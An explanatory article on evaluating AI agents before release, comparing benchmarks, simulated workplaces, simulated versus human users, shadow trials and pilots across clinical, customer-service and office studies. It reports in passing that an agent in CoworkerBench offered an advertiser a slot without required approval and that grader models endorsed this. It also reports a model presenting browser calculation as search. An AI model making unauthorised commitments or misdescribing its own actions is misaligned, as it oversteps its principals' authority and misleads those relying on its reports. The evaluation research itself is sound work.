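# Testing AI agents in simulated workplaces with real users before release

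## What a workplace simulation with real users measures

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Before releasing an agent, a developer normally runs it on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks scored automatically or with a rubric. Benchmarks don't involve any of the people who would use the system. A developer can also build a simulated workplace, which is a physical or digital copy of a work setting with invented cases and no real consequences. The developer then asks practitioners, people who do the job for a living, such as nurses, pilots or air traffic controllers, to do their usual work there with the agent's help.

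The case for involving real users is that some failures arise from the interaction between the system and the person using it, so running the system alone won't reveal them. The failures that ultimately matter are field failures, which occur in live use, with real work and real consequences. Whether practitioners in a simulation run into the same failures beforehand is an empirical question that is surprisingly hard to answer.

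### One agent, five stages of testing

In an invented example, a medical clinic uses an agent to help answer messages that patients send through its website. The agent looks up the patient's record and medication list and drafts a reply, which a nurse checks, edits and sends. One patient, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. The combination raises the risk of bleeding, but the medication list the agent retrieves is out of date and lacks the warfarin. The agent drafts a reply saying ibuprofen is fine, and the nurse, who has already handled forty messages that morning, sends it.

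A developer could look for this failure with a benchmark, in a simulated workplace with either simulated users or practitioners, in shadow mode, or in limited live use. These five stages reveal quite different things, but no standard sets their sequence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), for example, groups usability testing, shadow trials and pilots in one late phase of development.

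Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for almost exactly this task in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They paid clinicians to write careful replies to 300 real patient messages, had language models draft replies to the same messages, and used another model to match the two sentence by sentence. They scored recall (how much of the clinician's reply the draft already contained) and precision (how much of the draft the clinician would keep). Without any adaptation, three small models that a hospital could run on its own machines averaged 0.26 on recall and 0.07 on precision. The test is easy to repeat for every new model, but no clinician edited the drafts. The scoring assumes that a clinician would turn the draft into the reply they would have written anyway, which the nurse in the example did not do. Each model also received a summary of the patient's chart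 along with the message, so lookup errors could not occur.

Adding human raters only partly helps, because grading a draft at leisure is different from using it at work. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated the quality of drafts for 51 messages and how much editing the drafts seemed to need. The study did not establish whether better drafts save work or keep patients safe.

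Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that testing a model by itself cannot, even in principle, establish how it will behave once deployed. They treat deployed behaviour as a function of the model, the software around it (prompts, memory, interface, tools) and the setting, including the users. Model scores cannot determine that behaviour while the software and setting are free to vary. None of the eleven benchmarks they audited scored whether an answer helps its reader to check it, and checking is the nurse's job here. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. They found that the benchmarks were concentrated in computing and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of employment, and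 largely omitted interpersonal skills.

In the next stage, testers put the agent into a working copy of the clinic's software, with simulated users in place of people. A simulated user is a language model prompted to play the customer, patient or colleague who deals with the system under test. Testers can plant an outdated medication list, watch what the agent does over a whole exchange, and repeat the test hundreds of times with small variations. *SimClinician* (2025), a test environment for AI in mental health diagnosis, starts with synthetic clinicians because studies with real ones are expensive and need ethical approval, and because simulated ones make the experiment repeatable. Researchers can also simulate the workflow. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Dorosan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to cases where an algorithm correctly identifies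 patients at risk but the hospital lacks the staff or beds to treat them, which an accuracy score wouldn't show. Testers still don't know whether a real nurse would behave like the simulated one, which catches or misses the ibuprofen error depending largely on its model and prompt.

The developer brings in real nurses to use the clinic agent. Testers can then observe automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. They can see whether the nurses open the chart before pressing send, and whether that changes after an hour. *Technology induced error and usability*, by Kushniruk, Triola and colleagues, reports an early study of this kind with ordinary software. Ten physicians entered prescriptions into a handheld application while thinking aloud, and the researchers examined how usability problems related to prescribing errors.

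People take part in such a test in different roles. The nurse does her own job, but on an invented case. The person who writes in as the patient is a role-playing participant, a real person acting out a need or case that is not their own. This participant may describe a sore back more clearly than someone who has one.

A simulation can also be realistic in two ways. It has physical fidelity if it looks and feels like the workplace, and functional fidelity if it requires the same information, decisions and actions as the real work. A laptop in a meeting room, with forty queued messages, a searchable chart and a ringing phone, has little physical fidelity but a good deal of functional fidelity. An exact replica of the nurse's desk, where drafts arrive one at a time and there is no chart to consult, would look right but have little functional fidelity, and would probably be a worse test for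 this failure.

Even in a good simulation, the nurse knows that it is a simulation, which could easily make her read more carefully than on a normal workday. This is an example of the observer effect, a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being watched or tested. The counterpart in AI models is evaluation awareness, when they recognise that they are probably being tested. The simulation also includes only messages that somebody thought to invent.

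Shadow mode avoids the problem of invented messages. The developer runs the agent on live data while nobody acts on its output, which hospitals often call a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. On held-back historical images, the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. On new patients its AUC was 0.50, and at the chosen threshold it flagged every kidney. The patients had changed somewhat, but the main cause was the file format, because the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs brought the AUC back to about 0.85. Testing the model in a simulated clinic with the old images would not have revealed this problem.

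For the clinic agent, shadow mode would show how often real medication lists are out of date and how the hidden drafts differ from the replies nurses sent. It can't show what nurses do with a draft, because they never see one. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes hidden output as a safety advantage because it removes the risk of automation bias, but this also means the test can't detect that bias. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) therefore holds that a successful silent run does not by itself justify switching a system on.

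The remaining option is limited live use, in which a few nurses at one clinic use the agent with real patients and must approve each reply before it is sent. Everything in the ibuprofen example can happen here, including harm to the patient. The main weakness is the small number of messages. If such an error reached a patient once in 5,000 messages, a pilot of 2,000 messages would have about two chances in three of passing without one. A pilot in one clinic also gives little idea of how nurses elsewhere will behave, or how the same nurses will behave after a year of mostly good drafts.

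### What it means for a simulation to predict live use

Predictive validity is how closely results in a test match later results in live use. Suppose nurses in the simulation let through 10% of faulty drafts with one version of the agent and 20% with another, and in live use the figures are 25% and 45%. The simulation had relative validity, because it ranked the versions in the same order, but lacked absolute validity, because its figures were too low. Relative validity is enough for choosing between versions, but a clinic deciding whether the better version is safe enough to use needs something closer to absolute validity.

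Neither shows which failures a simulation will reveal. The natural measure for that is the catch rate, the share of failures that would occur in live use that a test reveals beforehand. A developer also needs the confirmed share, the share of failures found in simulation that would also occur in live use. The figures below are invented, and they count each kind of failure once, however often it happens.

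| Invented example | Would occur in live use | Would never occur in live use |
|---|---|---|
| Found in simulation | 12 | 6 |
| Not found in simulation | 8 | not countable |

Live use would produce 20 kinds of failure, and the simulation revealed 12 of them, for a catch rate of 60%. The simulation produced 18 findings, and 12 of those would also occur in live use, for a confirmed share of 67%. The other six might come from a clumsy mock-up, or from a role-playing patient who did something no real patient would do.

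Both measures have a history in software usability research. Andre (2000), in *Determining the Effectiveness of the Usability Problem Inspector*, calls them thoroughness and validity (a narrower use of "validity" than the one above) and compares them to recall and precision in document search. Andre expects a trade-off between them. Testers who write down every hesitation will catch more real failures, but they will also report more false ones for developers to investigate.

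A misspelt name and a dangerous drug combination count equally in a plain catch rate, so Andre also describes versions weighted by severity. Suppose 4 of the 20 failures are serious and each counts five times as much as one of the 16 minor ones, and the simulation found 1 serious failure and 11 minor ones. The weighted catch rate is (5 + 11)/(20 + 16), or 44%, and the rate for serious failures alone is 25%, so the plain rate of 12/20, or 60%, would be rather misleading for a clinic.

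### Why a successful test removes its own evidence

All 20 failures in the table are known, but in practice, as Andre points out, the true total can be known only once a system is in use and someone has collected data on every user, which hardly anyone can do. Some researchers instead pool the findings of all the methods they are comparing and treat the pool as the complete set of real failures. Every finding then counts as real, so every method's confirmed share is 100%. Others use a laboratory test with real users as the gold standard and grade cheaper methods against it. That is reasonable for ranking the cheaper methods, but it assumes that what users do in a laboratory predicts what they do at work, which is the question here.

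Comparing simulation findings with live failures is also misleading because developers usually fix what they find. Suppose the clinic agent's developer successfully fixes all 18 findings before release, and live use then produces 8 different failures. Comparing the simulation report with the incident log would give a catch rate of 0 out of 8 and a confirmed share of 0 out of 18. By these measures, a simulation looks less useful when it finds more of the agent's problems and the developer fixes more of them. If the findings are serious enough to stop the release, there is no incident log to compare.

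Warning systems in intensive care have the same problem. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. When clinicians respond to a correct warning by giving fluids and steroids, the patient's blood pressure stays up, and the warning is recorded as a false alarm.

One way around this is to withhold the fixes. Researchers run the simulation, seal the findings, release the version they tested, and count the failures that follow. Nobody could defend doing that with the warfarin error, so the design suits minor failures, or a system that a clinic already uses and whose incidents it already logs. Researchers can study even dangerous failures this way in shadow mode, where no draft reaches a patient, but only failures that occur without a nurse's involvement. They can also plant a known number of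 faults and count how many the practitioners run into, but Andre doubts that planted faults resemble natural ones, and the result depends heavily on who plants them.

Another option is to compare sites by giving some clinics the repaired version and others, for a while, the original. With the invented figures, clinics on the original would report 20 kinds of failure and clinics on the repaired version 8, and the 12 that make up the difference should be on the simulation's list. Clinics differ in their patients and staff, so the versions should be assigned at random. The ethical limit on withholding fixes applies here too. A gentler variant gives some clinics a version tested only on benchmarks and others a version that also went through simulation. This measures how much the simulation helped but doesn't yield a catch rate. Either way, somebody has to record every finding and what became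 of it, as John and Marks (1997) did in *Tracking the effectiveness of usability evaluation methods* when they followed the problems predicted by six evaluation methods through a development process.

The third design compares scores with later outcomes instead of examining individual failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used this approach at OpenAI, without involving practitioners, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a newer model write the next reply, measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared, and compared those rates with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the post-release rates, although they had updated the method after the model came out.

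The simulation's relative validity was good. When a live rate changed by at least half between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts on the same categories. Absolute validity was more mixed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, but one behaviour (using a web browser as a calculator while presenting it as a search) was 21 times as common in GPT-5.4 as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay set-up and the live product, which is in effect a failure of functional fidelity. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, a baseline against which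 any simulation should be tested.

Fixes can still distort the scores. OpenAI has used results from the method to inform mitigations, and a forecast that prompts a mitigation will later look too pessimistic. Comparing the forecast with what happens after release is most reliable when the version tested is the version released. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Because it replays what users have already written and stops after one new reply, it cannot show whether a user would send a bad draft without reading it.

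## Offices and customers played by language models, compared with people

A simulated user can keep answering, which a replay of old conversations cannot, so testers can follow an agent through a whole working day. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent a job in an invented organisation and has a language model play its colleagues. An earlier benchmark, TheAgentCompany (Xu and colleagues, 2024), sets agents to work in a simulated software company where language models also play colleagues, but mostly as sources of information for a technical task. *CoworkerBench* keeps the technical work easy, and the hard part is knowing whose approval is needed, what a customer may be told and when to wait for someone else.

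### How the simulated day runs

The benchmark has 100 tasks in 60 occupations. The agent starts with a job title, a name, an email address and a folder of standing documents, such as the staff handbook. It finds its first work in the inbox rather than being assigned a task, and more work arrives during the day by mail, chat and calendar.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap open model, plays all 482 coworkers, about five per task. It receives a description of who each coworker is and what they want that day, but not the rules the researchers write for each coworker. For example, one coworker must not agree before 10:30 to leave a disputed dashboard figure unchanged. Keeping the rules separate lets a second model check afterwards whether the coworker stayed in character.

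Coworkers act only when something the agent sends or changes reaches them, or when the task's script triggers them, so they can't set off long exchanges among themselves. The clock moves only when the agent acts. Each turn takes 30 simulated seconds, whichever model is being tested, and the agent can also choose to wait, so missed deadlines result from the agent's judgement rather than its computing speed.

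The tasks have 566 checks, each stating one thing the agent must or must not do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also grades the runs. It must quote evidence for every ruling, and ordinary code confirms that the quotation exists. A run passes only if every check passes. Before using a task, the researchers play through a reference day that must pass all the checks and about seven deliberately wrong days that must fail the relevant ones.

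After each run, software checks whether the scripted events happened as written, and voids the run if they didn't. In one set of 810 runs, it voided nine because the agent's model provider failed, two because a coworker did not send a scripted line word for word, and one because some coworker turns were lost. This keeps script failures from affecting the scores, but a simulated coworker can follow the script exactly and still behave unlike a real colleague.

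In one task the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. At 16:05 an advertiser asks whether the show is still on at 9:00 that evening, because a group is gathering to watch it. The agent should answer that the 9:00 slot is off or at risk and that the sales manager will be in touch. The advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, shows that the sales manager decides on any replacement slot. The agent may not suggest one, even tentatively, until the sales manager has agreed to it in writing.

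OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent in the study, worked through this day three times at its highest reasoning setting. It passed all 12 checks once. The other two times, it rebuilt the schedule and informed its colleagues, but offered the advertiser a slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those two attempts, it later wrote that no replacement date was confirmed, but by then the advertiser was treating the slot as available.

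This inconsistency is common. On the 94 tasks with three graded runs, Astra 6.2 succeeded at least once on 84.0% and every time on 50.0%. Reporting only the first figure would overstate how much a customer could rely on the agent, since a deployed agent gets one attempt at each day.

Barres and colleagues also sorted the checks by what makes them difficult. On average, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks, which an agent can pass alone with what it was given. They passed 69.7% of the organisational checks, where the right action depends on other people, and only 61.3% of the organisational checks that call for discretion and fairness. With more reasoning, agents failed to do something required 30% less often, but did something forbidden only 10% less often.

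Without the checks, graders mostly missed these failures. Five models read 446 runs and judged whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of them objected to fewer than 40% of the failed runs. On the two bad television days, all 30 readings were favourable, and 19 described and endorsed the unapproved offer. The usefulness of a simulated office therefore depends on what its designers thought to check, and writing those checks took the researchers, reviewers and a quality-control team a great deal of work.

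### Professionals in the agent's seat

In a separate study, 54 professionals from business and financial operations did the agent's job, with the same inboxes and simulated coworkers. They completed 254 workdays on 36 tasks, on a clock running eight times faster than real time. In the main experiment, 21 of them did eight tasks each, half alone and half with an AI assistant that could read and send messages for them. They met 39.6% of the checks and fully passed 6.2% of the days when working alone, compared with 59.6% and 24.4% with the assistant.

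These are not fair estimates of how well professionals do their jobs, because the companies were new to the participants and the clock ran fast. Participants said they would, or probably would, have met 204 of 286 missed checks in their own work. Their estimates of their own scores were unrelated to their actual scores and were 27 points too high on average.

The people who rated the simulated workplace gave its realism 3.8 out of 5. They complained that the simulated coworkers were terser and more formal than real colleagues, and that the rules about hierarchy were stricter than at their own workplaces.

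The days with the assistant come closest to the practitioner tests described earlier, because a person was responsible for work that an AI system partly did. The assistant did most or all of the work on 96 of the 173 days, and 18 people caught a mistake in its work. The assistant ran on Astra 6. On the same eight tasks, Astra 6 alone at its highest setting met 70.0% of the checks, compared with 59.6% for people with the assistant, but it fully passed 8.6% of days, compared with their 24.4%. The conditions differed too much to say why, since the assistant could not open documents and the people were working against a fast clock. But a developer could not have predicted how people would do with the assistant from the model's score alone.

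### Simulated customers beside 451 people

The most direct evidence on simulated users comes from customer service. τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues released in 2024, has become a standard test of customer service agents. A language model receives a short description of a customer's goal, such as returning an air purifier, and plays that customer in a chat. The agent must follow the company's policies and use software tools to change orders or bookings. When the chat ends, the test automatically compares the company's database with the expected result.

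*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups of participants covered the full set, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 models playing the customer.

The User-Sim Index summarises the differences between simulated users and people as the mean of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of these concern behaviour, and each is an average of the scores for several behaviours. A behaviour with the value M among simulated users and H among people scores 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100. For instance, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3% of theirs, which gives 2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100, or about 48.

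For the fifth score, which measures outcomes, the researchers grouped tasks into five levels of difficulty, calculated the absolute difference between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people at each level, and averaged the differences. The last score compares survey ratings of the agent. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator overall.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People with other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 with people |
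|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the user reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Questions, pushback, doubt and certainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusation, changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | The agent's success at each level of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
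| Ratings | Survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Mean of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The 16.7-point gap between people and the best simulator is hard to interpret on its own. Communication style accounts for about two-fifths of it, including punctuation habits such as how often a message contains a dash. Task outcomes account for only about 4%. Still, an outcome score of 88.1 means that the agent's success rate was off by about 12 percentage points on average, which matters far more than punctuation to a developer deciding whether to release an agent.

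Human customers often wrote very short messages, with 29.0% containing three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. They also gave information a little at a time. In the air purifier task, a human customer answered a request for identification with just a name and postcode and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full, polite sentences and finished in three turns.

When an agent pulled up the wrong airline booking, a human customer repeated "Wrong reservation" without elaborating, while the simulated customer apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. When GPT-4o played the customer, it suggested an alternative like this in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. The measure is approximate because it counts certain phrases anywhere in a conversation, not only after the agent makes a mistake.

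Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulated customers put the agent in an "easy mode". The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate users than with people, but the researchers attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

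Making a simulator harder to deal with is not straightforward either. On 50 tasks, instructions to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration made GPT-5-mini less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap in task outcomes grew.

The automatic measure of success is also open to question. Participants rated as successful 70.6% of the tasks that failed the database check, and rated a third of the tasks that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The check used information that participants could not see, so they were not necessarily right. But a developer who wants satisfied customers should be wary of relying on the database check alone, whether a person or a language model plays the customer.

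### Whether the errors run in the same direction

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reported a similar comparison with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent was GPT-4o throughout. Its success rate across τ-bench's 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of about 9 points came entirely from the choice of simulated user. Two developers comparing their agents' published scores could easily mistake such a difference for progress if they didn't check which model had played the customer.

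Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated users with people on 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. The agent failed all five runs of the hardest tasks and succeeded in all five runs of the easiest. With American participants as customers, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The researchers conclude that simulated users lead to underestimates of performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates on moderately difficult ones.

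Much of the apparent contradiction between the hardest tasks and the "easy mode" finding may come from how the difficulty levels were defined. The hardest tasks were those with a simulated success rate of zero, so any error on them had to be an understatement. With only five runs, a task that the agent completes with simulated users one time in five has about a 33% chance of failing every run and being counted among the hardest. Even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would therefore appear to understate success on tasks selected this way. The same effect overstates success on the easiest tasks, where simulated success was 100% and success with people could not be higher. New simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the pattern remains.

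A simple average is less sensitive to this problem. The six levels of simulated success run from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so their mean is 50%, compared with 45.2% for American participants. In both studies, agents did better on average with simulated customers than with people, by about 5 points here and by up to 14 in the larger study. The two studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so these gaps are not really comparable. The evidence that simulated customers overstate success on average is fairly good, but neither study supports a fixed correction that a developer could subtract from a simulated score.

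The average success rate also hides large differences between speakers of different dialects. In the United States, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. A developer who tests with one polite simulated customer would miss this failure, which would then appear in live use.

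Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was responsible. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the user in 62.2%. A developer working from the simulated failures would therefore spend more time on the agent's mistakes and less on helping people who misunderstand a question or leave something out.

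Some of those human errors may not occur in live use, though, because the participants in both studies were role-playing. Someone who skims a written brief can forget to ask for a refund to a particular card, but a customer with a real refund at stake probably wouldn't. Real customers may also be angrier, or give up sooner. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed conversations in which a participant played the role badly, as judged by a language model. This makes the data cleaner but could also exclude some of the confused and half-hearted behaviour that an agent meets in practice. The human figures are a better guide to live use than the simulated ones, but they still come from a simulation.

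### Realism and usefulness can come apart

A simulator that writes like a person may still be a poor test of an agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users who asked agents to build things such as web apps and games. Some simulated users were told to approve broken work, others pursued the wrong goal, and others favoured one agent. The researchers then checked whether existing measures of simulator quality gave the faulty users lower scores. Measures adapted from three earlier projects detected five or six of the ten faults. The measures behind the User-Sim Index detected none, though they were designed for customer service.

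The new set of measures that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose detected all ten planted faults. This is limited evidence, because the same team chose the faults, and Andre's doubt about whether planted faults resemble natural ones applies here too. Their comparison of six simulators on 351 real user sessions is more informative. The simulator that best reproduced a reference ranking of agents was not the one that behaved most like the users. A rather unrealistic simulated customer might still have relative validity if it is equally unrealistic with every agent.

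The two studies with human customers can't show whether simulated users have this relative validity, because each paired people with only one agent. There is some evidence that agents' rankings stay the same when the simulator changes. Barres and colleagues had three different models play the coworkers on 30 tasks and found no significant change in any agent's success rate, and the same agent ranked first each time. However, the test was small and could have missed a change of several points.

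*OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used a language model to play the workplace software, inventing the response to each command. Rankings from different simulators agreed on 85.7% of pairs of agents when the simulators were capable enough. GPT-5.2 was the best agent tested but the worst simulator, so developers shouldn't assume that the strongest available model will make the best simulator. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with people, since the simulators may all be too polite.

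### The case for simulated users

Cost is the most obvious argument for using language models instead of people. Barres and colleagues paid professionals at least $100 per workday, while computing for the agents themselves cost $0.06 to $7.54 per run, excluding the simulated coworkers and the grading. They planned 6,000 agent runs. Paying professionals for 6,000 workdays would have cost at least $600,000, and recruiting enough of them would have been even harder.

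Simulated users also let testers repeat a day exactly. To measure Astra 6.2's inconsistency, testers had to give it the same day three times, with simulated colleagues who remembered nothing from earlier attempts. Human colleagues would remember the advertiser and the contract from the first attempt, so testers would need new people for every repetition. Testers repeat a day to find failures that occur only sometimes, which a single demonstration is likely to miss.

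With simulated users, developers can explore many versions of an agent without exposing customers to the bad ones. As a practical compromise, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and reporting whether the agents still rank in the same order. Developers of medical chatbots who use simulated patients could do the same.

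### Simulated scores beside live results

Nobody has yet shown that scores on CoworkerBench, τ-bench or the User-Sim Index predict results in live use. The closest evidence for customer service comes from the digital bank Nubank. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared 1,000 real conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of an agent that had handled customers' questions about card deliveries. The same automatic grader scored both sets. The four versions' average scores in simulation were highly correlated with their average scores in live use.

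The team then used simulated customers to develop a successor that handled a wider range of requests. In a live experiment, the successor raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human support by 4.9 percentage points. It also raised customer satisfaction, scored from −100 to 100, by 36.69 points. The team later screened 29 configurations of openly available models in over 16,000 simulated conversations and tried the chosen model with real customers. The share who finished without human support rose by another 8.82 points, but satisfaction did not change significantly.

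This is good evidence that simulation can help a company find better agents. It is weaker evidence that simulated results predict real ones, because the correlation is based on only four versions and the live experiments compared new agents with old ones rather than comparing agents chosen through simulation with agents chosen another way. Customers never met the candidates that failed the screening, so nobody knows how many would have done well. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the simulator.

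Two studies also compare simulated users with real ones in online shopping and food delivery, although they concern systems that recommend products rather than agents. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) used 55 past live experiments on a food platform and found that its simulated users tracked the real outcomes better than rival simulators did. *UserArena* (2026) compares several simulators with one live experiment in which a shopping site changed how it ranked products. The best simulator reproduced 71% of the real change in how often people clicked, several others reproduced less than 20%, and two general-purpose GPT-6 models overestimated it. As in OpenAI's replay study, relative validity was better than absolute validity.

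Much of this success also depends on records of past behaviour. Alcobaça and colleagues set aside 4,000 real conversations to configure their simulated customers, and the food platform's simulated users were based on real people's earlier purchases and preferences. The developer of a new kind of agent has no such records before its first release and must rely on a general-purpose model to predict what a customer or colleague would do.

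## Members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

A developer without records of past conversations can cheaply replace real users with a benchmark or with a general-purpose model that plays the user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared both substitutes with real people in a setting where mistakes can cause harm. Participants asked a chatbot what might be causing a set of symptoms and what to do about them.

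### The same ten cases, with and without people

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. They revised each one until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 to role-play patients. In one brief, the patient was a 20-year-old student who suddenly got a very severe headache at the cinema. Each brief also included irrelevant details of the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

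The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Everyone chose a course of action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. An answer counted as correct if any of those conditions was on the doctors' list. Each group produced 600 responses.

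The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people using chatbots, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a correct condition. A developer who had seen only the 94.9% figure would have expected the chatbots to help, but they seem to have made people slightly worse at naming conditions.

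The gap of 60 percentage points between models and people is harder to interpret. The models received the full text of a case that doctors had written to be unambiguous, which no patient would type into a chatbot. The scoring also favoured long lists because it did not penalise wrong guesses, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither problem affects the comparison with the control group, whose members read the same briefs and answered the same questions, so that comparison is stronger evidence that the chatbots did not help.

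### Where the information was lost

Accuracy fell in two stages. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with over 90% for each model when it had the full scenario. This was a drop of roughly 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the chatbots' suggestions and the participants' final answers.

To find out what went wrong before the model suggested a condition, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Participants added symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario never gave the location, severity or frequency of the pain, which a doctor would have asked about.

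The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In another, a model recommended calling both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Two people given the brain haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to seek emergency care, but it suggested to the other that this might be a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room, according to the transcript in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

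Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency between very similar messages. But only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of a brain haemorrhage. GPT-4o failed partly because it didn't ask the other person how the headache started. Its answer was still bad given the message it received, since meningitis was also on the doctors' list for this scenario.

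More was lost after the chatbots made their suggestions. They mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants picked out the good suggestions barely better than chance. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) is consistent with this. Five physicians rated answers to patient-style questions from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots. Ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. With so few raters this is only suggestive, but it suggests that a score for medical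 accuracy would overlook how hard answers are for laypeople to understand, or even reward the harder ones.

### Exam scores and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tested whether a benchmark could have predicted these results. From MedQA, a widely used set of medical licensing exam questions, they selected 236 about the conditions in their scenarios and compared each model's score with the success rate of the people who used it. The models' scores were nearly always higher than their users' success rates, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored over 80% while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

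This is a fairly rough test of MedQA. Only six questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned brain haemorrhage, so a single question could change a score by 10 points or more, and that much noise would weaken any correlation. Still, a developer choosing a benchmark would face the same problem, because a large general exam contains few questions on any one situation.

The simulated patients came closer to the human average, but they also overstated success, as simulated customers did in the τ-bench comparisons. They were told to use everyday language, keep messages short and behave as if they had no medical knowledge. But GPT-4o has medical knowledge, which probably helped the simulated patients recognise good suggestions.

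A simulation can get the average success rate wrong and still identify the difficult scenarios, which would be a form of relative validity. To check this, the researchers plotted the simulated success rate on each scenario against the human one and fitted a straight line for each model. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulated results did not predict how people would do.

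| Model | Slope for course of action | Slope for naming conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
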